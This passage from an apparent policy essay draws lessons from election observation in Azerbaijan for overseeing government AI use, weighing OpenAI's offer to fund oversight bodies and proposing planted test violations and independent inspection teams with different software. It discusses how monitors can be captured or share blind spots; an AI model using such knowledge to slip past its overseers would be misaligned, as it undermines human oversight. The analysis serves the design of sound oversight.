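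Sending several missions helped, because without ODIHR the public would have had little to set against the favourable statement. But the government could choose whom to admit. For the 2015 parliamentary elections, ODIHR wanted to send 30 long-term and 350 short-term observers. Azerbaijan would accept only six long-term and 125 short-term observers, so ODIHR stayed away, as did the European Parliament and the OSCE's parliamentarians. PACE went anyway, a few months after passing a resolution that repeated its favourable verdict on 2013. The Investigation Body recommended that PACE should in principle not observe an election when ODIHR has good reasons not to.

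### OpenAI's offer to oversight bodies

A monitor of state AI may need computing power, models and engineers that few organisations have, apart from the companies that supply the government. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI offered democratic governments' oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products, to be provided over the following year.

OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) argues that small teams with "paper-era methods" cannot review systems that work at machine speed. The argument is good, given how many prompts the Pentagon's AI platform receives. OpenAI also plans to test tools that would show reviewers the inputs and outputs of an AI-assisted decision and which other software the AI used.

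The offer includes safeguards. OpenAI says it does not oversee the government and should not. The oversight bodies would control the evidence and the findings, which only authorised officials could see. The tools would work with other companies' models "where feasible".

The objection to the offer is that OpenAI supplies the Pentagon's classified networks, so an oversight body that accepted could end up using OpenAI's money and software to examine the company's own models and one of its customers. OpenAI has a stake in how well its models do in a review, and it also has reason to keep the Pentagon happy after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

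Nothing suggests that OpenAI wants to influence anyone's findings, but inspectors who depend on it could still become cautious. Five million dollars is roughly what Norway's EOS Committee spent in all of 2025. A body that size could build its working methods around free credits within a year, then have to find the money to continue or develop new methods when the credits ran out.

OpenAI's safeguards deal with only part of this. If inspectors control their findings, OpenAI cannot soften a report. But if the software failed to flag the one log entry in which an officer used a model to track a journalist, the inspectors would never know there was anything to report. Software that ran on a rival's model might catch the entry, but the promise to make the tools work with other models is qualified.

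The election defences would help here, with some changes:

- **Funding.** The ban on money from the government under observation should extend to its suppliers. A legislature could instead charge every AI supplier a fee and let the oversight body spend the proceeds as it liked, including on a competitor's products.
- **Disclosure.** The body should publish what it receives from each supplier. Its staff should declare shares, consulting work and job offers, and someone outside the body should check the declarations. Suppliers should have no say in who joins, since interested parties do try to place their friends. In 2007 Kazakhstan's embassy in Washington tried to pack an OSCE mission with people friendly to its government, according to The Economist.
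- **Method.** Inspectors could plant known violations in a set of test logs and publish the share that the software finds. If it found 150 out of 200, they would know that it catches about 75% of violations of that kind, give or take six percentage points. It might do worse on kinds that nobody had thought to plant.
- **Code of conduct.** Inspectors could agree not to work for a supplier for two years after leaving. Too long a ban would put off the engineers the body most needs, because suppliers employ so many of them.

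Turning OpenAI down altogether could also be a mistake, because a team with no software might miss far more than a team with imperfect software. An oversight body could accept the training, which helps its staff judge any company's tools, but pay for the software it relies on.

### When only one body can see the evidence

The remaining defence, having several missions observe at once, is the hardest to apply to AI monitoring. In 2013 any accredited group could observe at polling stations, and the election commission published preliminary results for each station, so people who had not been there could examine the figures. If a government lets only one cleared body see its AI logs, other monitors can criticise that body's report but cannot check it.

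A captured monitor would then be much more useful to the government than PACE's delegation was to Azerbaijan, because there would be no second monitor to contradict it, as ODIHR did. The government could get a captured monitor without inviting a friendly group, either by waiting for an independent one to become lenient or by using its control over clearances and appointments to change the inspectors.

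A second cleared team would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. Suppose one team's software misses 20% of the unlawful uses in a set of logs. If a second team also misses 20%, but independently, together they miss only 4%:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

If both teams use the same model and it misses the same cases each time, they still miss 20%. Two formally independent bodies could therefore be little better than one if both had accepted tools from the same supplier.

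A parliament could let the governing parties appoint one team and the opposition another. Each team would draw its own sample of logs, use different software and write down its conclusions before seeing the other's. The teams could then publish how often they had disagreed, even if the cases had to stay secret. This would roughly double the cost and let more people see the secrets, so a government might reasonably accept it only for systems that can direct force or watch large numbers of citizens.

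If a second team is impossible, the law could require the agency to keep the logs under seal for a later team. The judges who examined PACE's work more than four years after the election could read emails and question witnesses, but they could not watch the count. Later AI inspectors could rerun the same searches on the same logs with better software, and the first team would know that when it wrote its report.
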